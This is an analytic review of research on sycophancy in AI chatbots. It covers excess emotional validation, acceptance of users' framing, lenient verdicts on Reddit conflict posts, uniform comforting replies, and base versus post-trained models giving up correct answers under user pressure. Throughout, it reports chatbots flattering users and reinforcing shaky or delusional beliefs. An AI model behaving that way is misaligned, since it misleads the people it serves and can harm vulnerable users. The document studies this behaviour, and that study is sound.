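Cheng, Yu and colleagues asked eight chatbots the 3,027 questions: GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash and five open models from Meta and Mistral. The chatbots offered emotional validation in 76% of answers, compared with 22% for people. They accepted the user's framing in 90% of answers, compared with 60% for people, and used indirect language in 87%, compared with 20%.

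Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ELEPHANT*, extended the test to 11 models, GPT-5 among them, and got 72%, 88% and 84%. They express the gap between a model and people as

excess = average over all questions of (model's label − person's label)

where the label is 1 if an answer shows the behaviour and 0 if it doesn't. On validation the excess ranged from 0.29 for Qwen2.5 to 0.59 for Llama 3 8B, with GPT-5 at 0.44. No model came near zero, which is what copying people's answers in proportion would give. Size made no consistent difference within the Llama or Mistral families.

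The other half of the first study used r/AmITheAsshole, a subreddit where people describe a conflict and the community decides whether they were in the wrong. The researchers took 2,000 posts where the top comment blamed the poster and 2,000 where it cleared them. The chatbots cleared the poster in 42% of the cases where the top comment had blamed them. One poster had found no bins in a park and left bags of rubbish hanging from a tree. The top comment blamed the poster because visitors to a park without bins are expected to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o replied, "Your intention to clean up after yourselves is commendable".

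That 42% is an average of two versions of the test, 44% when the chatbot could give only a verdict and 40% when it answered freely. People's error rate is zero only because the test treats the top comment as the right answer, although Reddit users constantly disagree about these posts. The chatbots also made the opposite error, condemning about a quarter of the posters whom the community had cleared. When restricted to a verdict, GPT-4o was very lenient, clearing 52% of the condemned posters and condemning only 5% of the cleared ones. Gemini 1.5 Flash was much harsher, clearing 18% of the condemned posters and condemning 47% of the cleared ones. Most of the models favored the user, but the degree varied a great deal between developers.

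A test in the 2026 version depends less on Reddit's judgment. GPT-4o rewrote 1,591 conflicts so that the person at fault told the story, and each model then judged both tellings. On average, the models cleared the narrator in both tellings 48% of the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash did so in 15% of pairs and Llama 3 8B in 68%. The models could choose between only two verdicts, so a model that found neither person much at fault would also have to clear both. This may account for some of the 48%, but it can hardly explain why Llama 3 8B cleared both narrators more than four times as often as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash.

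The same version also reports tests on 3,777 statements from r/Advice that contain a shaky assumption, such as the belief that a partner doesn't care. Models accepted the assumption in 86% of cases. The dataset has no human answers, so the researchers compared the models with a random 50% baseline, and the result doesn't show whether chatbots accept such assumptions more often than people do.

### What the judge counts as validation

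Critics of ELEPHANT argue that it defines validation too broadly. *FIGS* (2026) reports that ELEPHANT's judge flags any acknowledgement of the user's feelings, even when the rest of the reply is correct and independent. *Lowering the Bar for Everyone* (2026) reports that the judge marks 73 to 92% of warm replies from Qwen-family models as validating, even though those replies also tell the poster they are at fault. By that standard, the clinician's answer to the man who saw signals in his neighbours' headlights would count as sycophantic. Removing the warmth doesn't solve the problem either, since most of the replies that the FIGS researchers designed to minimise all three ELEPHANT scores failed a separate test of whether the validation was appropriate.

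The gap of about 50 points is therefore a difference in warmth, and it could exist even if chatbots agreed with users no more often than people do. Evidence that chatbots agree more often has to come from the framing scores and the r/AmITheAsshole verdicts, and the framing scores have their own problem.

Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, had two people relabel 100 chatbot answers without knowing which model wrote each one. The GPT-4o judge found framing acceptance in 53% of the answers, while the two people found it in 31% and 36%. The judge's agreement with them on this behaviour was 0.30 for one and 0.19 for the other, where 0 is chance. Cheng and colleagues had reported at least 0.65 for every behaviour. If the judge overcounts by this much, the 90% figure for chatbots is too high. The 60% figure for people came from the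 same judge and may also be too high, in which case the gap between them could remain.

### Newer models

Klem and Peters also report the most recent rerun, from April and May 2026. They used 1,000 of the posts that r/AmITheAsshole had condemned and 1,000 of the two-sided pairs. They sent each prompt to four chatbots, both through the programming interface (API) that developers use and through the ordinary website. The figures are percentages, and the website figures are averages of three attempts.

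| Model | Validation, API | Validation, website | Framing accepted, API | Framing accepted, website | Both sides cleared, API | Both sides cleared, website |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74 | 89 | 63 | 59 | 11 | 21 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 82 | 93 | 45 | 60 | 22 | 38 |
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 96 | 96 | 63 | 93 | 20 | 45 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 89 | 90 | 62 | 63 | 82 | 43 |

On the two-sided test, models did not generally become less likely to clear both parties over a year of releases. The earlier models did so in 15% of pairs (Gemini), 15% (Claude), 22% (GPT-5) and 65% (DeepSeek). The newer models from the same developers, tested through the API, did so in 11%, 22%, 20% and 82%, respectively. Because the samples overlap but are not identical, only DeepSeek's increase looks large enough to take seriously.

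ChatGPT accepted the poster's framing in 63% of answers through the API and 93% on the website. This difference complicates the search for a cause, because some of the behaviour evidently comes from how a company deploys a model after training. Websites add instructions, routing and safety layers that users don't see, and Klem and Peters can't tell which of these is responsible. The original ELEPHANT figures, most of which came through APIs, may therefore understate how much of this behaviour ordinary users see.

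The rerun has three limitations. OpenAI replaced GPT-5.3 as ChatGPT's default while the researchers were still collecting answers. They did not score any human replies, so their figures show how often chatbots validate but not how much more often they do so than people. They also left out the 3,027 advice questions, which Yang and colleagues have since put to open models saved at successive stages of training.

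### One shape of comfort

Chatbots' comforting replies also resemble one another much more than people's do. To measure this, Gueorguieva and colleagues defined ten tactics that a reader can identify in a text, including validation, paraphrasing, advice, questions and self-disclosure. In their first study, annotators marked every tactic in replies to 101 Reddit posts. GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2.5 together wrote 303 of the replies, and paid writers with a background in psychology wrote 290.

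With a letter for each tactic, a reply becomes a string of letters, and the researchers looked for a pattern that would fit as many strings as possible. The one they settled on begins

X? [PV]+ [XE]? [AIP]+

X is an expression of emotion, P a paraphrase, V validation, E encouragement, A advice and I information. A question mark means "at most once", and a plus sign means "one or more of these, in any order". So a reply may open with "I'm so sorry". It then restates the person's situation, tells them their feelings make sense, perhaps encourages them, and gives advice. The full pattern allows two more rounds of reassurance followed by advice.

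The pattern fitted 83% to 90% of the replies from each model and 40% of those from the paid writers, but the researchers had tuned it on these same replies, which inflates the fit. On fresh replies from GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Qwen3 to the 1,000 Reddit posts, it fitted 60% to 83%, compared with 6% of the top-rated Reddit comments. The models had a limit of 150 words and the people had none, which may have made the models' replies a little more alike, but this seems unlikely to explain a tenfold difference.

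In the first study, the models never disclosed anything about themselves, whereas 17% of the paid writers did. The models also rarely asked questions. GPT-4 Turbo did so in 6% of replies, Llama 3.1 in 11% and Qwen2.5 in 1%. Scholich and colleagues compared chatbots with therapists and also found that the chatbots rarely asked questions.

How often the paid writers used each of the ten tactics correlated at only 0.37 with the Reddit commenters' use, but at 0.94 to 0.98 with the models'. Chatbots comfort people much as a hired writer with some background in psychology does when asked for a good answer to a post. Developers have paid people to write example answers in much this way for supervised fine-tuning, so the resemblance fits the fine-tuning account better than imitation of forums. This evidence is only suggestive, because articles by psychologists and charities are also on the web and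 may offer comfort in the same way.

Bergner, Winder and Hildebrand (2026), in *Empathy on Demand*, found a similar contrast when the problem was verbal abuse. They asked laypeople, licensed mental-health professionals and four models how someone should respond to messages ranging from "You're an idiot" to "You deserve to die". GPT-4o rated the emotional validation in each of the 3,652 answers on a scale from 1 to 7. The models averaged 5.92, laypeople 2.60 and professionals 2.44. The models' scores varied less, with a standard deviation of 0.35 compared with about 1.5 for each group of people.

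A chatbot scorer may favour its own style. When 431 people rated a sample of the answers, the order was the same but the gap was much smaller, with GPT-4o's replies at 5.25, laypeople's at 4.38 and professionals' at 4.07. Professionals writing a short reply to a stranger were no more validating than laypeople, so even a corpus rich in clinicians' forum comments would not necessarily teach a model to validate.

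These studies mostly ask for a single reply. *HEART* (2026) used 300 support conversations of several turns each. Twelve people shared the work of continuing them, three to a conversation, and 16 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, continued them too. Judges who didn't know who had written what preferred the model's reply in 46.8% of comparisons and the person's in 35.8%, with the rest tied. (Some of the researchers work for Hippocratic AI, whose own model came second in the ranking.)

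HEART then sorted the replies into 15 counselling strategies. Models relied on reassurance, acknowledgement and encouragement, while people used the strategies more evenly. The difference was modest, with a gap between the most and least used strategies of 60 percentage points for people and 71 to 80 for the model families. It was clearest in the 20 conversations where the person seeking support was angry or refused help. People tended to name the tension or set a limit, while models repeated the reassurance that had worked elsewhere. Twenty conversations are too few for a firm conclusion, but a supporter who can only reassure is poorly equipped to help someone who needs to be told "no".

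A model that reproduced people's replies in proportion to their frequency in its pretraining text would validate about one user in five, and on a support forum it would talk about its own life in two replies out of three. Chatbots instead usually validate the user and never talk about their own lives. Copying alone can't explain both differences. Either something in the prompt leads the model to imitate one kind of writer from that text, or a later stage of training selects for that kind.

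## How prediction could turn mixed text into one-sided replies

A model that imitates people should comfort others about as often as people do, but chatbots do it far more often. This objection to the imitation explanation is serious because it follows from how pretraining works.

Pretraining reduces a model's average surprise at real text. Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, explain that this pulls the model's probabilities towards the frequencies in the text. Suppose 22% of the replies to some kind of post are validating, and the model gives such replies a probability of 76%. (These are ELEPHANT's figures for people and for chatbots.) The model's average extra surprise per reply is

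0.22 × log₂(0.22 / 0.76) + 0.78 × log₂(0.78 / 0.24) ≈ 0.93 bits

which is nearly the uncertainty in a coin toss. Training over trillions of tokens should remove an error of that size wherever such replies are common.

Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, extend the argument from words to meanings. A predictor is calibrated if things it gives a 70% probability happen 70% of the time. Suppose a base model gives an answer a 70% probability, counting every wording of it, but answers given that probability are right only 60% of the time. Moving some probability away from all those wordings would reduce the model's error, and the change is simple enough that pretraining should already have made it. On four question-answering datasets, base models that answered in a word or a sentence were well calibrated, but their post-trained versions were not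 reliably so.

The objection holds only if the model can predict what kind of answer it will give before it starts writing, and if the questions make up a reasonable share of the pretraining text. The first condition seems plausible for validation, since the first few words usually set the tone. Questions about everyday relationship troubles probably meet the second, but posts that state a delusion may be too rare for pretraining to correct a bad estimate of how people answer them. The objection is therefore weaker for delusions than for ordinary unhappiness.

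Kang and colleagues compared the probability a model gives to real people's next turns in a conversation with the probability it gives to its own. In base models the two were nearly equal, as they should be if a model imitates human conversation well. The post-trained versions gave their own turns a much higher probability than people's.

Base models are still imperfect samplers. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports how far models' answers fall from a target distribution, measured by total variation distance, which for a yes-or-no behaviour is the difference between two rates. The distance was 0.236 for the OLMo 2 base model and grew at every later stage of training, reaching 0.442. Even if an error of 0.236 carried over to replies to distress and entirely favoured comfort, it would account for less than half of the gap between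 22% and 76%.

Calibration guarantees the right proportions only for a given context, however, and a private chat is a different context from a Reddit thread.

### Whose reply the model predicts

A base model has read many kinds of writer, and the text in front of it makes some of them more likely than others to write the next turn. If k stands for a type of speaker,

P(reply | context) = sum over k of P(k | context) × P(reply | k, context)

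The weight of speaker type k, P(k | context), is the probability that someone of that type writes next, given the text so far. P(reply | k, context) is the probability that such a person would write that particular reply there. Kang and colleagues use a continuous version of the formula, in which k covers a speaker's emotions, beliefs and goals. The corpus doesn't label these, so the model has to infer them from the text. The persona is the character the model is in effect writing as. The persona selection model, an account of what post-training does, starts from the same idea.

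The numbers in this example are invented for illustration.

| Speaker | Share of replies that validate | Weight in an open forum | Weight in a private, helpful chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peer supporter | 70% | 0.15 | 0.60 |
| Blunt commenter | 10% | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Professional | 30% | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| All replies | | 24% | 52% |

In the example, validation more than doubles in the private chat because the writers are different people, even though nobody changes how they write. A perfectly calibrated model would reproduce both totals. The calibration objection therefore doesn't refute the view that a chat window resembles supportive conversation more than it resembles the web at large.

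By Bayes' rule, a speaker type's weight is proportional to how common the type is multiplied by how typical the context is of its conversations. Between the two columns, the ratio of peer supporters to blunt commenters goes from 1:4 to 6:1, a factor of 24, so the chat must be 24 times as typical of peer supporters' conversations as of blunt commenters'. Three independent clues, each three times as common in peer supporters' conversations, would be enough, since together they give a factor of 27. These could be a one-to-one layout, a long first-person message and a polite request for help.

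There is some evidence that models infer a speaker in this way. *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (2023) proposes that models infer from the context what kind of author is writing and continue as that author would. Its experiments use classifiers that predict from a model's internal activations whether its next response will be truthful. Kang and colleagues found that a short sample of someone's dialogue can make a base model write in that person's manner.

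Facts about a person help prediction much less. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) tested whether putting details such as age, education and clinical diagnosis before transcripts of psychology experiments helped models predict what each participant did. The benefit ranged from −0.02 to 0.02 standard deviations, which is practically nothing. A chat falls somewhere between these cases, because the user's message is a good sample of the user's writing but gives little information about the person who will reply.

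Private, helpful conversations are also scarce in web crawls. The nearest public text is help-desk logs, interviews, fictional dialogue and, since late 2022, chatbot transcripts that users have posted. A model that learned to validate from ChatGPT's answers is imitating text, but that text already reflects another company's post-training.

Peer supporters are also a poor match for chatbots because they talk about themselves. If they had a weight of 0.60 and talked about themselves as often as the Reddit supporters whom Gueorguieva and colleagues studied, about four replies in ten would include a story from the model's supposed life. Released chatbots almost never tell such stories. Either the chat leads the model to imitate some other warm speaker who doesn't talk about themselves, or post-training has removed the stories and kept the warmth.

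A model that imitates a mixture of writers also can't validate more often than the most validating writers in it. In the example the limit is 70%, below the 76% that chatbots reached in ELEPHANT. Real corpora contain writers who nearly always validate, such as people leaving condolences, but the chat would have to lead the model to imitate almost no one else.

### Like-minded text

A user's message also carries opinions, and text that follows an opinion tends to share it, because people gather in forums with others who think as they do and a writer's next paragraph usually agrees with the last. A model can therefore predict agreement accurately without being trained to please users. Studies disagree about how far base models do this. Yao and colleagues note that Perez and colleagues found in 2022 that large pretrained models agreed with users' stated opinions, while a 2023 rerun on OpenAI's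 base models found little or no such agreement.

The mechanism could matter more for delusions than for politics, because very few people write about a particular delusion except those who hold it. One example is the man who thinks his neighbours are signalling to him with their headlights. If, again with invented numbers, general advice boards hold 200 times as many posts as a forum for people who believe they are under surveillance, but a forum post is 300 times as likely to resemble his, then 60% of such posts come from the forum (300 against 200). So do most of the replies to them in a model's training data. A small community can therefore dominate what the model learns about a rare message while hardly affecting what it learns about sadness or divorce.

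No corpus count shows whether real numbers are similar to these. The argument also works only if the model associates a private chat with the forum, and it might equally associate the message with a psychiatric case report or a thriller.

The agreement that Yao and colleagues measured in base models seems to come only partly from like-minded opinions appearing together in text. They varied who made a claim about a multiple-choice question, from a professor who specialises in the topic to a stranger who "gets these things wrong almost every time". They also included a sentence that mentioned an option without endorsing it, to separate the effect of a claim from that of a mention. Every base model gave more weight to the professor than to an unreliable source. If agreement came only from similar opinions appearing together, the professor's expertise shouldn't matter much. The pattern fits a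 model that treats a claim as evidence about the right answer, as a sensible reader would.

A man who says he has watched the headlights for a month offers something like testimony, but his message may also mark him as an unreliable source. A deluded user's confidence could therefore shift a base model towards his view or away from it, and the multiple-choice tests don't settle which.

Like-minded text also doesn't explain why chatbots give in when challenged. People in online arguments often defend themselves when someone objects, so a model trained on that text should often hold its position, as Yao and colleagues' base models mostly did. A chatbot that first doubts the headlights and then apologises for it therefore probably didn't learn the apology from forums.

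### Choosing the likeliest reply

A model produces probabilities, and a separate procedure called decoding turns them into text. If decoding samples at random according to those probabilities, it preserves the proportions the model learned. *Data Feedback Loops* (2022) contrasts this with always choosing the top prediction, which is not guaranteed to preserve them and can amplify a bias in the data.

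Most systems have a setting between these two, the temperature T. It changes each probability p as follows, after which the results are rescaled to add up to 1:

new p ∝ p^(1/T)

At T = 1, the probabilities stay the same. As T falls towards zero, the probability of the most likely option approaches 100%. If the model in the example made a single choice between validating and not validating, the private chat's 52% would rise to 54% at T = 0.5, 60% at T = 0.2 and 69% at T = 0.1. It would reach 100% if the model always took the more likely option.

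The open forum's 24% instead falls to 9% at T = 0.5 and to zero as T approaches 0. Low-temperature decoding amplifies whichever kind of reply is more common, so it can't support the imitation explanation unless something else has already produced a majority of validating replies.

A chatbot chooses its reply one token at a time, so a style found in a minority of replies can still supply the most likely first token. Suppose that 24% of replies validate and half of these begin with "I'm", while the other 76% begin in so many ways that no single opening exceeds 5%. "I'm" then has a probability of at least 12% and is the most likely first token. Stock phrases could therefore make sympathetic replies more common in a chatbot's output than in its training text. This is consistent with the uniform template that Gueorguieva and colleagues found in chatbots' comforting replies, but they studied finished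 chatbots, so their result can't separate the effects of decoding from those of training.

*Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) compared sampling temperatures when models answered survey questions as members of particular groups. At low temperatures, all or nearly all answers to several questions fell on a single option. Raising the temperature restored the variety but also produced more invalid answers, and the researchers settled on 0.9. The survey questions had fixed options, whereas a reply to a request for comfort can be worded in many ways.

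Binz and colleagues give a reason to doubt that sharpening explains much of the difference between base models and chatbots. A model that had only become more deterministic would keep the same top answer to each question, so its top answers should match people's choices at least as often as before. Post-trained models' top answers matched less often. Post-training therefore changes which answer comes first, and preference training in particular makes highly rated replies more likely.

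### Long conversations

The people in the court cases talked to ChatGPT for months. Each reply the model writes is based on the whole conversation so far, including its own earlier replies. Once it has validated someone, it is continuing a text in which one party validates, so it becomes more likely to reply as the kinds of speakers who would have written that text.

In the invented example, 24% of replies in the open forum validate. If the model happens to draw a validating reply, the weight of peer supporters rises from 0.15 to 0.44, and the probability that the next reply validates rises to 43%. That probability reaches 58% after a second validating reply and 65% after a third, even though the user has supplied nothing new.

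A first reply that doesn't validate lowers the probability to 18%. The average over the two branches is

0.24 × 42.5% + 0.76 × 18.2% ≈ 24%

exactly where it began. For a calibrated model that samples, conditioning on its own words makes each conversation more one-sided without changing the overall share of validating replies. Some conversations become consistently sympathetic, and more become consistently blunt. To get a general drift towards validation, something must favour one branch. Users may do this themselves, if they stay in conversations that comfort them and leave those that don't, in which case the longest conversations would be the most validating ones. A deluded user also restates the belief turn after turn, which adds evidence in the same direction each time.

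Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, describe the accumulation mathematically. For two possible personas,

log odds after the conversation = log odds before it + log(likelihood of the conversation under one persona / its likelihood under the other)

Each exchange adds to the last term. Because a probability is an S-shaped function of log odds, behaviour changes slowly at first, then quickly, then levels off. The researchers tested this by showing models a growing number of yes-or-no answers in character (one character believes that life has no meaning) and measuring the probability that the next answer would match. The curves had the predicted shape. Their main model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, had already been through post-training, and the answers in its context were all in character, which is rare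 in real conversations.

For base models, the most direct evidence comes from Armstrong (2026), in *Written Once, Read Differently*. He placed a "Yes" or a "No" in the model's own previous turn, as its answer to a question such as whether chess is a sport, and then asked something else about chess. The effect of the planted answer is

coupling = log-odds of "Yes" after a planted "Yes" − log-odds of "Yes" after a planted "No"

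A positive coupling means the first answer pulls the second the same way. The experiment tested 22 models, three of them base models, on 3,600 pairs of questions. In each model, the coupling depended mostly on one direction in the internal activations. Removing that direction left at most 17% of the coupling, while removing a random one left it largely intact.

Armstrong also pushed the activations a fixed distance along that direction. In base models this moved the second answer the opposite way for 0 to 21% of questions, compared with 14 to 49% in their instruction-tuned versions. So a model's own earlier words influence its later answers even before post-training, as the imitation explanation requires, and instruction tuning makes that influence less uniform. But two yes-or-no questions about chess differ greatly from months of talk about a conspiracy. Kang and colleagues observe that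 base models can lose track of a speaker's intentions over long contexts, so the influence may be strong from one turn to the next and still fade over a long conversation.

Studies of longer exchanges are consistent with this account but don't isolate the mechanism. *Old Habits Die Hard* (2026) reports that a post-trained Llama 3.1 answered the same question differently depending on what came before, generally more often when the conversation had stayed on one topic. *AI Psychosis* (2026) reports that delusion-related language rose over the course of conversations with an at-risk group of users, with all three model families tested, but stayed flat or fell with a comparison group. All the models in that study were finished chatbots or close to it, and the at-risk users' own messages would increase this language even if the model contributed nothing.

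### What base models would have to show

A model that only imitates its training text can validate users far more in some settings than in others, accept a rare belief because most people who write about it hold it, and stay on whichever side a conversation began. Imitation alone can't easily produce a model that, at a temperature of 1, validates three in four users from the first reply, regardless of layout, and never mentions a life of its own.

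A test on base models should therefore draw many replies per message at a temperature of 1 and vary the setting while keeping the message fixed. If a chat setting makes the model more likely to predict supportive speakers, validation should be high in a private-chat layout and much lower in a general forum's. If the rate barely changes, the mixture argument's main answer to the calibration objection fails. The human baseline has to come from the same kind of setting, since the open forum's 22% is weak evidence of how people reply in private. Longer tests should start some conversations with a sceptical reply and others with a validating one, to see whether each tone persists.

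Base models are hard to compare with post-trained models because they often ramble or invent further questions. *Gemma Needs Help* (2026), a study of distress-like language in models, therefore supplies the first part of each reply and measures how both kinds of model continue it. This makes the comparison fair, but the supplied opening is also evidence about who is speaking. A warm opening taken from a chatbot would make the base model more validating through the mechanism Armstrong measured.

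Yang and colleagues gave the models a plain question-and-answer prompt and used GPT-4o-mini to discard incoherent replies. They then used the same judge to score the remaining replies and a set of human answers. Discarding replies could favour speakers who write tidily, and testing only one prompt layout can't show whether a more intimate one would draw more sympathy. The base models should also be trained on text that predates ChatGPT or contains no chatbot transcripts, and Yang and colleagues' models were not. Even so, they found that acceptance of the user's framing was already high in the base models, while emotional validation jumped at supervised fine-tuning.

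## Agreement with the user in base models, and whether it grows with size

Most tests of agreement in base models give the model a user's opinion and then ask it a question. A base model that already sides with the user must have learned this from text, as the imitation explanation requires. But the users in these tests share views on politics or philosophy, or guess at the answer to an exam question, and aren't in distress, so the results concern deference and capitulation.

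### The tests of 2022 and 2023

Perez and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, built the test that most later work reuses. Each prompt begins with a short biography in which the user describes their background and beliefs, then asks a question with two possible answers, one of which matches those beliefs. The questions cover politics, philosophy and natural language processing (NLP) research. A model that ignored the biography would pick the matching answer about half the time.

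In 2022 a team at Anthropic reported that larger models chose the answer that agreed with the user more often, up to the largest tested, at 52 billion parameters. The scores were similar after any number of RLHF steps, including none. The team found agreement in pretrained models worrying but perhaps to be expected, since the models learn from online discussions among like-minded people.

Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023) ran the same questions on Google's PaLM models in *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models*. Agreement rose by 19.8% from 8 to 62 billion parameters, and by another 10.0% from 62 to 540 billion. Instruction tuning also raised agreement, by 26.0% in the smallest model. For PaLM, instruction tuning meant supervised fine-tuning on existing language tasks, so raters' preference for flattery can't explain this increase. Wei and colleagues suggest that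 these tasks may not have taught the model to distinguish a user's opinions from their instructions.

They saw no clear reason why size should matter, but guessed that larger models are better at working out which answer fits the user. If so, some of the increase in agreement comes from better reading comprehension. A small model might be just as inclined to agree but fail to see which option counts as agreeing.

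The blogger nostalgebraist, whose rerun Yao and colleagues cite among the conflicting evidence, got a different result with OpenAI's models. On a few hundred of the NLP questions, the base models curie and davinci picked the user's answer 48% and 49% of the time, and a newer base model, code-davinci-002, did so 57% of the time. Of the models OpenAI had trained further, text-davinci-001 reached 60%, text-davinci-002 reached 95% and text-davinci-003 reached 93%. Only text-davinci-003 had been trained with reinforcement learning. OpenAI had fine-tuned the other two partly on answers that raters scored highly, and nostalgebraist suspected that different feedback data explained the jump from text-davinci-001 to text-davinci-002.

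### The dispute over Anthropic's starting model

The Anthropic result looked odd because a well-calibrated base model has little reason to be confident that the Assistant shares the Human's politics. The prompt labels the two speakers Human and Assistant but contains no information about the Assistant. Calibration is a problem for the imitation explanation for the same reason.

Perez suggested that the two analyses might have counted differently. Perez and colleagues had counted the questions on which the agreeing answer was more likely, while the rerun had averaged the probabilities of agreeing. A model that gives the agreeing answer a 55% probability on every question would score 100% by the first method and 55% by the second. Using Anthropic's method left the OpenAI results nearly unchanged. So did ending the prompt with Anthropic's exact wording, which moved davinci from 53.7% to 56.7%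 and a later base model, davinci-002, from 53.5% to 52.6%.

Other readers doubted that the Anthropic model with no RLHF was a base model. An earlier Anthropic recipe had started RLHF from a model already trained to behave as though it had just read fourteen sample conversations with a polite, helpful assistant, a step Anthropic calls context distillation. If the 2022 models had been through it, their agreement could have come from those conversations and not from web text. Perez replied that the paper used no context distillation.

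In his reading, the model's answer averages over all the assistants it might be writing, because the prompt doesn't describe the Assistant, and the score is roughly the share of them who agree with the user. He accepted that a single prompt layout was not conclusive. Because of the mixture of speakers, the 2022 figure reflects that one layout as much as the model.

The disagreement remained unresolved. A researcher with access to the base version of GPT-4, OpenAI's flagship model in 2023, later reported a score of 56.7% on 1,000 questions, so agreement with the user evidently doesn't always grow with size. A difference in the two companies' training text could explain the disagreement, but outsiders can't check because neither company has published its text.

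### Push and firmness

Yao and colleagues use "firmness" for the lead that a model's own answer has before the user makes a claim, and they measure push as the amount by which the claim cuts that lead. The answer changes only when the push is greater than the firmness.

Suppose a model favors the right answer over a user's wrong guess by 2 in natural log-odds, or about 7 to 1. If the user's guess shifts the log-odds by 3, the model favors the wrong answer by nearly 3 to 1 and changes its answer. In a model that starts at 6, or about 400 to 1, the same shift leaves the right answer ahead by about 20 to 1. Counting changed answers would identify only the first model as sycophantic, even though the guess shifted both models by the same amount.

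Yao and colleagues measured both quantities in 13 open-model checkpoints with 7 or 8 billion parameters, four of them base models, on four sets of multiple-choice questions. Post-training multiplied firmness by roughly 2 to 20, depending on the model and the questions, while accuracy changed by only a few points on three of the four sets. The released models therefore changed their answers less often than their base models did, although the user's claim pushed them at least as strongly.

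In every base model, a claim in the prompt made the model more likely to choose the option it named. Much of this effect came from the mention alone, since a sentence that merely mentioned B had between half and all of the effect of a professor saying that the answer was B. In the base models, a professor's claim or the user's own opinion multiplied the odds of the suggested answer by about 2.7 compared with a bare mention. A claim from a stranger described as unreliable had almost no effect beyond that of a bare mention.

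Post-training mostly kept the ranking of different kinds of claims but changed how strongly some models weighted them. Yao and colleagues checked whether one kind of claim outweighed another in both a base model and the chatbot made from it, and the two models agreed in 196 of 200 checks. After post-training, claims from a professor or the user weighed two to four units more than a bare mention in OLMo 2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral, while models built on Llama 3.1 stayed close to their base model. Models seem to learn to treat a claim as evidence during pretraining, and some post-training recipes then make that tendency several times stronger.

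Capitulation showed a different pattern. After the model had answered correctly, the user replied, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", giving no reason and naming no other answer. Yao and colleagues sorted the questions into fifths by firmness and counted how often each model dropped its answer. They could measure only three of the base models because OLMo 2's base model stopped answering with a letter in the second turn. Except in Qwen2.5's two least firm fifths, those three dropped at most 20% of their answers in any fifth, and they dropped almost none of their firmest. The released models dropped more than half of their least firm answers and between 6% and 52% of their firmest.

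This change appears as early as supervised fine-tuning, and preference training does not always add to it. In Tülu 3, the fine-tuned checkpoint gave way to the user most often and preference training reduced the rate, while in OLMo 2 the rate grew at each training stage.

Base models sometimes give in to the user. When the user's second message named an alternative ("I think the answer is B"), the Llama 3.1 base model switched to it on about half the questions, however firm its answer had been, while Mistral's base model kept its firmest answers. Post-trained models switched on 61% to 100% of questions overall. OLMo 2 gave up all its firmest answers at each post-training stage, but Qwen2.5's released model was an exception and kept about three quarters of its firmest answers. A model that gives up firmly held answers as readily as loosely held ones isn't weighing the user's view as evidence,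 and Yao and colleagues call this compliance.

These measurements are based on a single token, the letter of the answer, in a two-turn exchange. They don't cover models that reason at length before answering.

### Size, for opinions and for facts

Yao and colleagues repeated part of their experiment with Llama 3.1 at 70 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 at 14, 32 and 72 billion. The base models hardly became firmer with size. Their leads stayed between 2 and 5 units from 7 billion to 72 billion parameters, and the user's "I think the answer is B" shifted the largest about as much as the smallest. If anything, the user's opinion had less influence relative to the professor's in larger base models. It outweighed the professor's by 0.75 units in the smallest Llama base model but by only 0.13 in the 70-billion version. Across the Qwen2.5 base models, the difference went from 0.5 units in the user's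 favour to 0.5 in the professor's as size increased.

De Marez, De Bruyne and Daelemans (2026), in *Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models*, covered a wider range, with 56 models from 0.3 to 32 billion parameters. They paired factual questions with plausible wrong answers, kept only the questions a model could answer, and added one of 13 kinds of pressure. Averaged over all the models, the model's answer changed 17% of the time when the user was very unsure of the wrong answer, 47% when the user was very sure, and 55% when an expert endorsed it. The rate stayed below 1% when users said who they were, such as a child or a professor, but endorsed no answer.

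Among base models, the rate of changed answers didn't clearly rise or fall with size. De Marez and colleagues show that this reflects two opposing trends. From the smallest to the largest base model in each family, the true answer's lead grew by a median of 2.9 units, but the pressure also moved the larger model 0.85 units further. The growth in the lead seems to conflict with Yao and colleagues' findings, but their smallest model had 7 billion parameters, and much of the growth may happen below that size.

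Instruction-tuned models, by contrast, became steadily harder to sway as they grew, and were more robust than their base models in 17 of 23 matched pairs. Five of the six exceptions had 4 billion parameters or fewer. On identical questions, instruction tuning cut the rate of changed answers from 23.3% to 16.3%, mainly by enlarging the lead. Relative to the spread of its own leads, a tuned model was no more resistant to pressure than its base. These paired comparisons use only 87 distinct questions, so the exact figures could change with a different set.

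On questions of fact, then, base models don't show the increase in agreement with size that Perez and Wei saw on questions of opinion. The difference may arise because models have only weak preferences between answers to opinion questions. Wei and colleagues confirmed that when the user's opinion was removed from the prompt, their models had no preference for the answer that would have matched it. With no average preference to overcome, even a weak push from the user's opinion can decide the answer, so small differences in push between model sizes could produce large differences in agreement. This is a conjecture, since the work on push and firmness used questions with right answers.

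The size results also limit how far anyone can extrapolate to ChatGPT. Only the opinion tests support the prediction that a much larger base model would defer more, and OpenAI's base models are the ones that didn't show this increase.

### Following one model through pretraining

Some developers publish checkpoints from partway through pretraining. Huang and Cai tested 741 checkpoints, 504 of them from pretraining, across 30 lineages (a lineage is one model's path from early training to release). At the end of its first pretraining stage, OLMo 3 7B dropped its verdict more often after an opposing opinion than after an idle remark, with a difference in rate of 0.24. Within 2,000 steps of mid-training, when instruction-and-answer data first appeared, the difference was 0.59. The rate at which the model gave way to a bare challenge such as "Are you sure?" also rose, a little later and by less,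 from about zero to 0.17.

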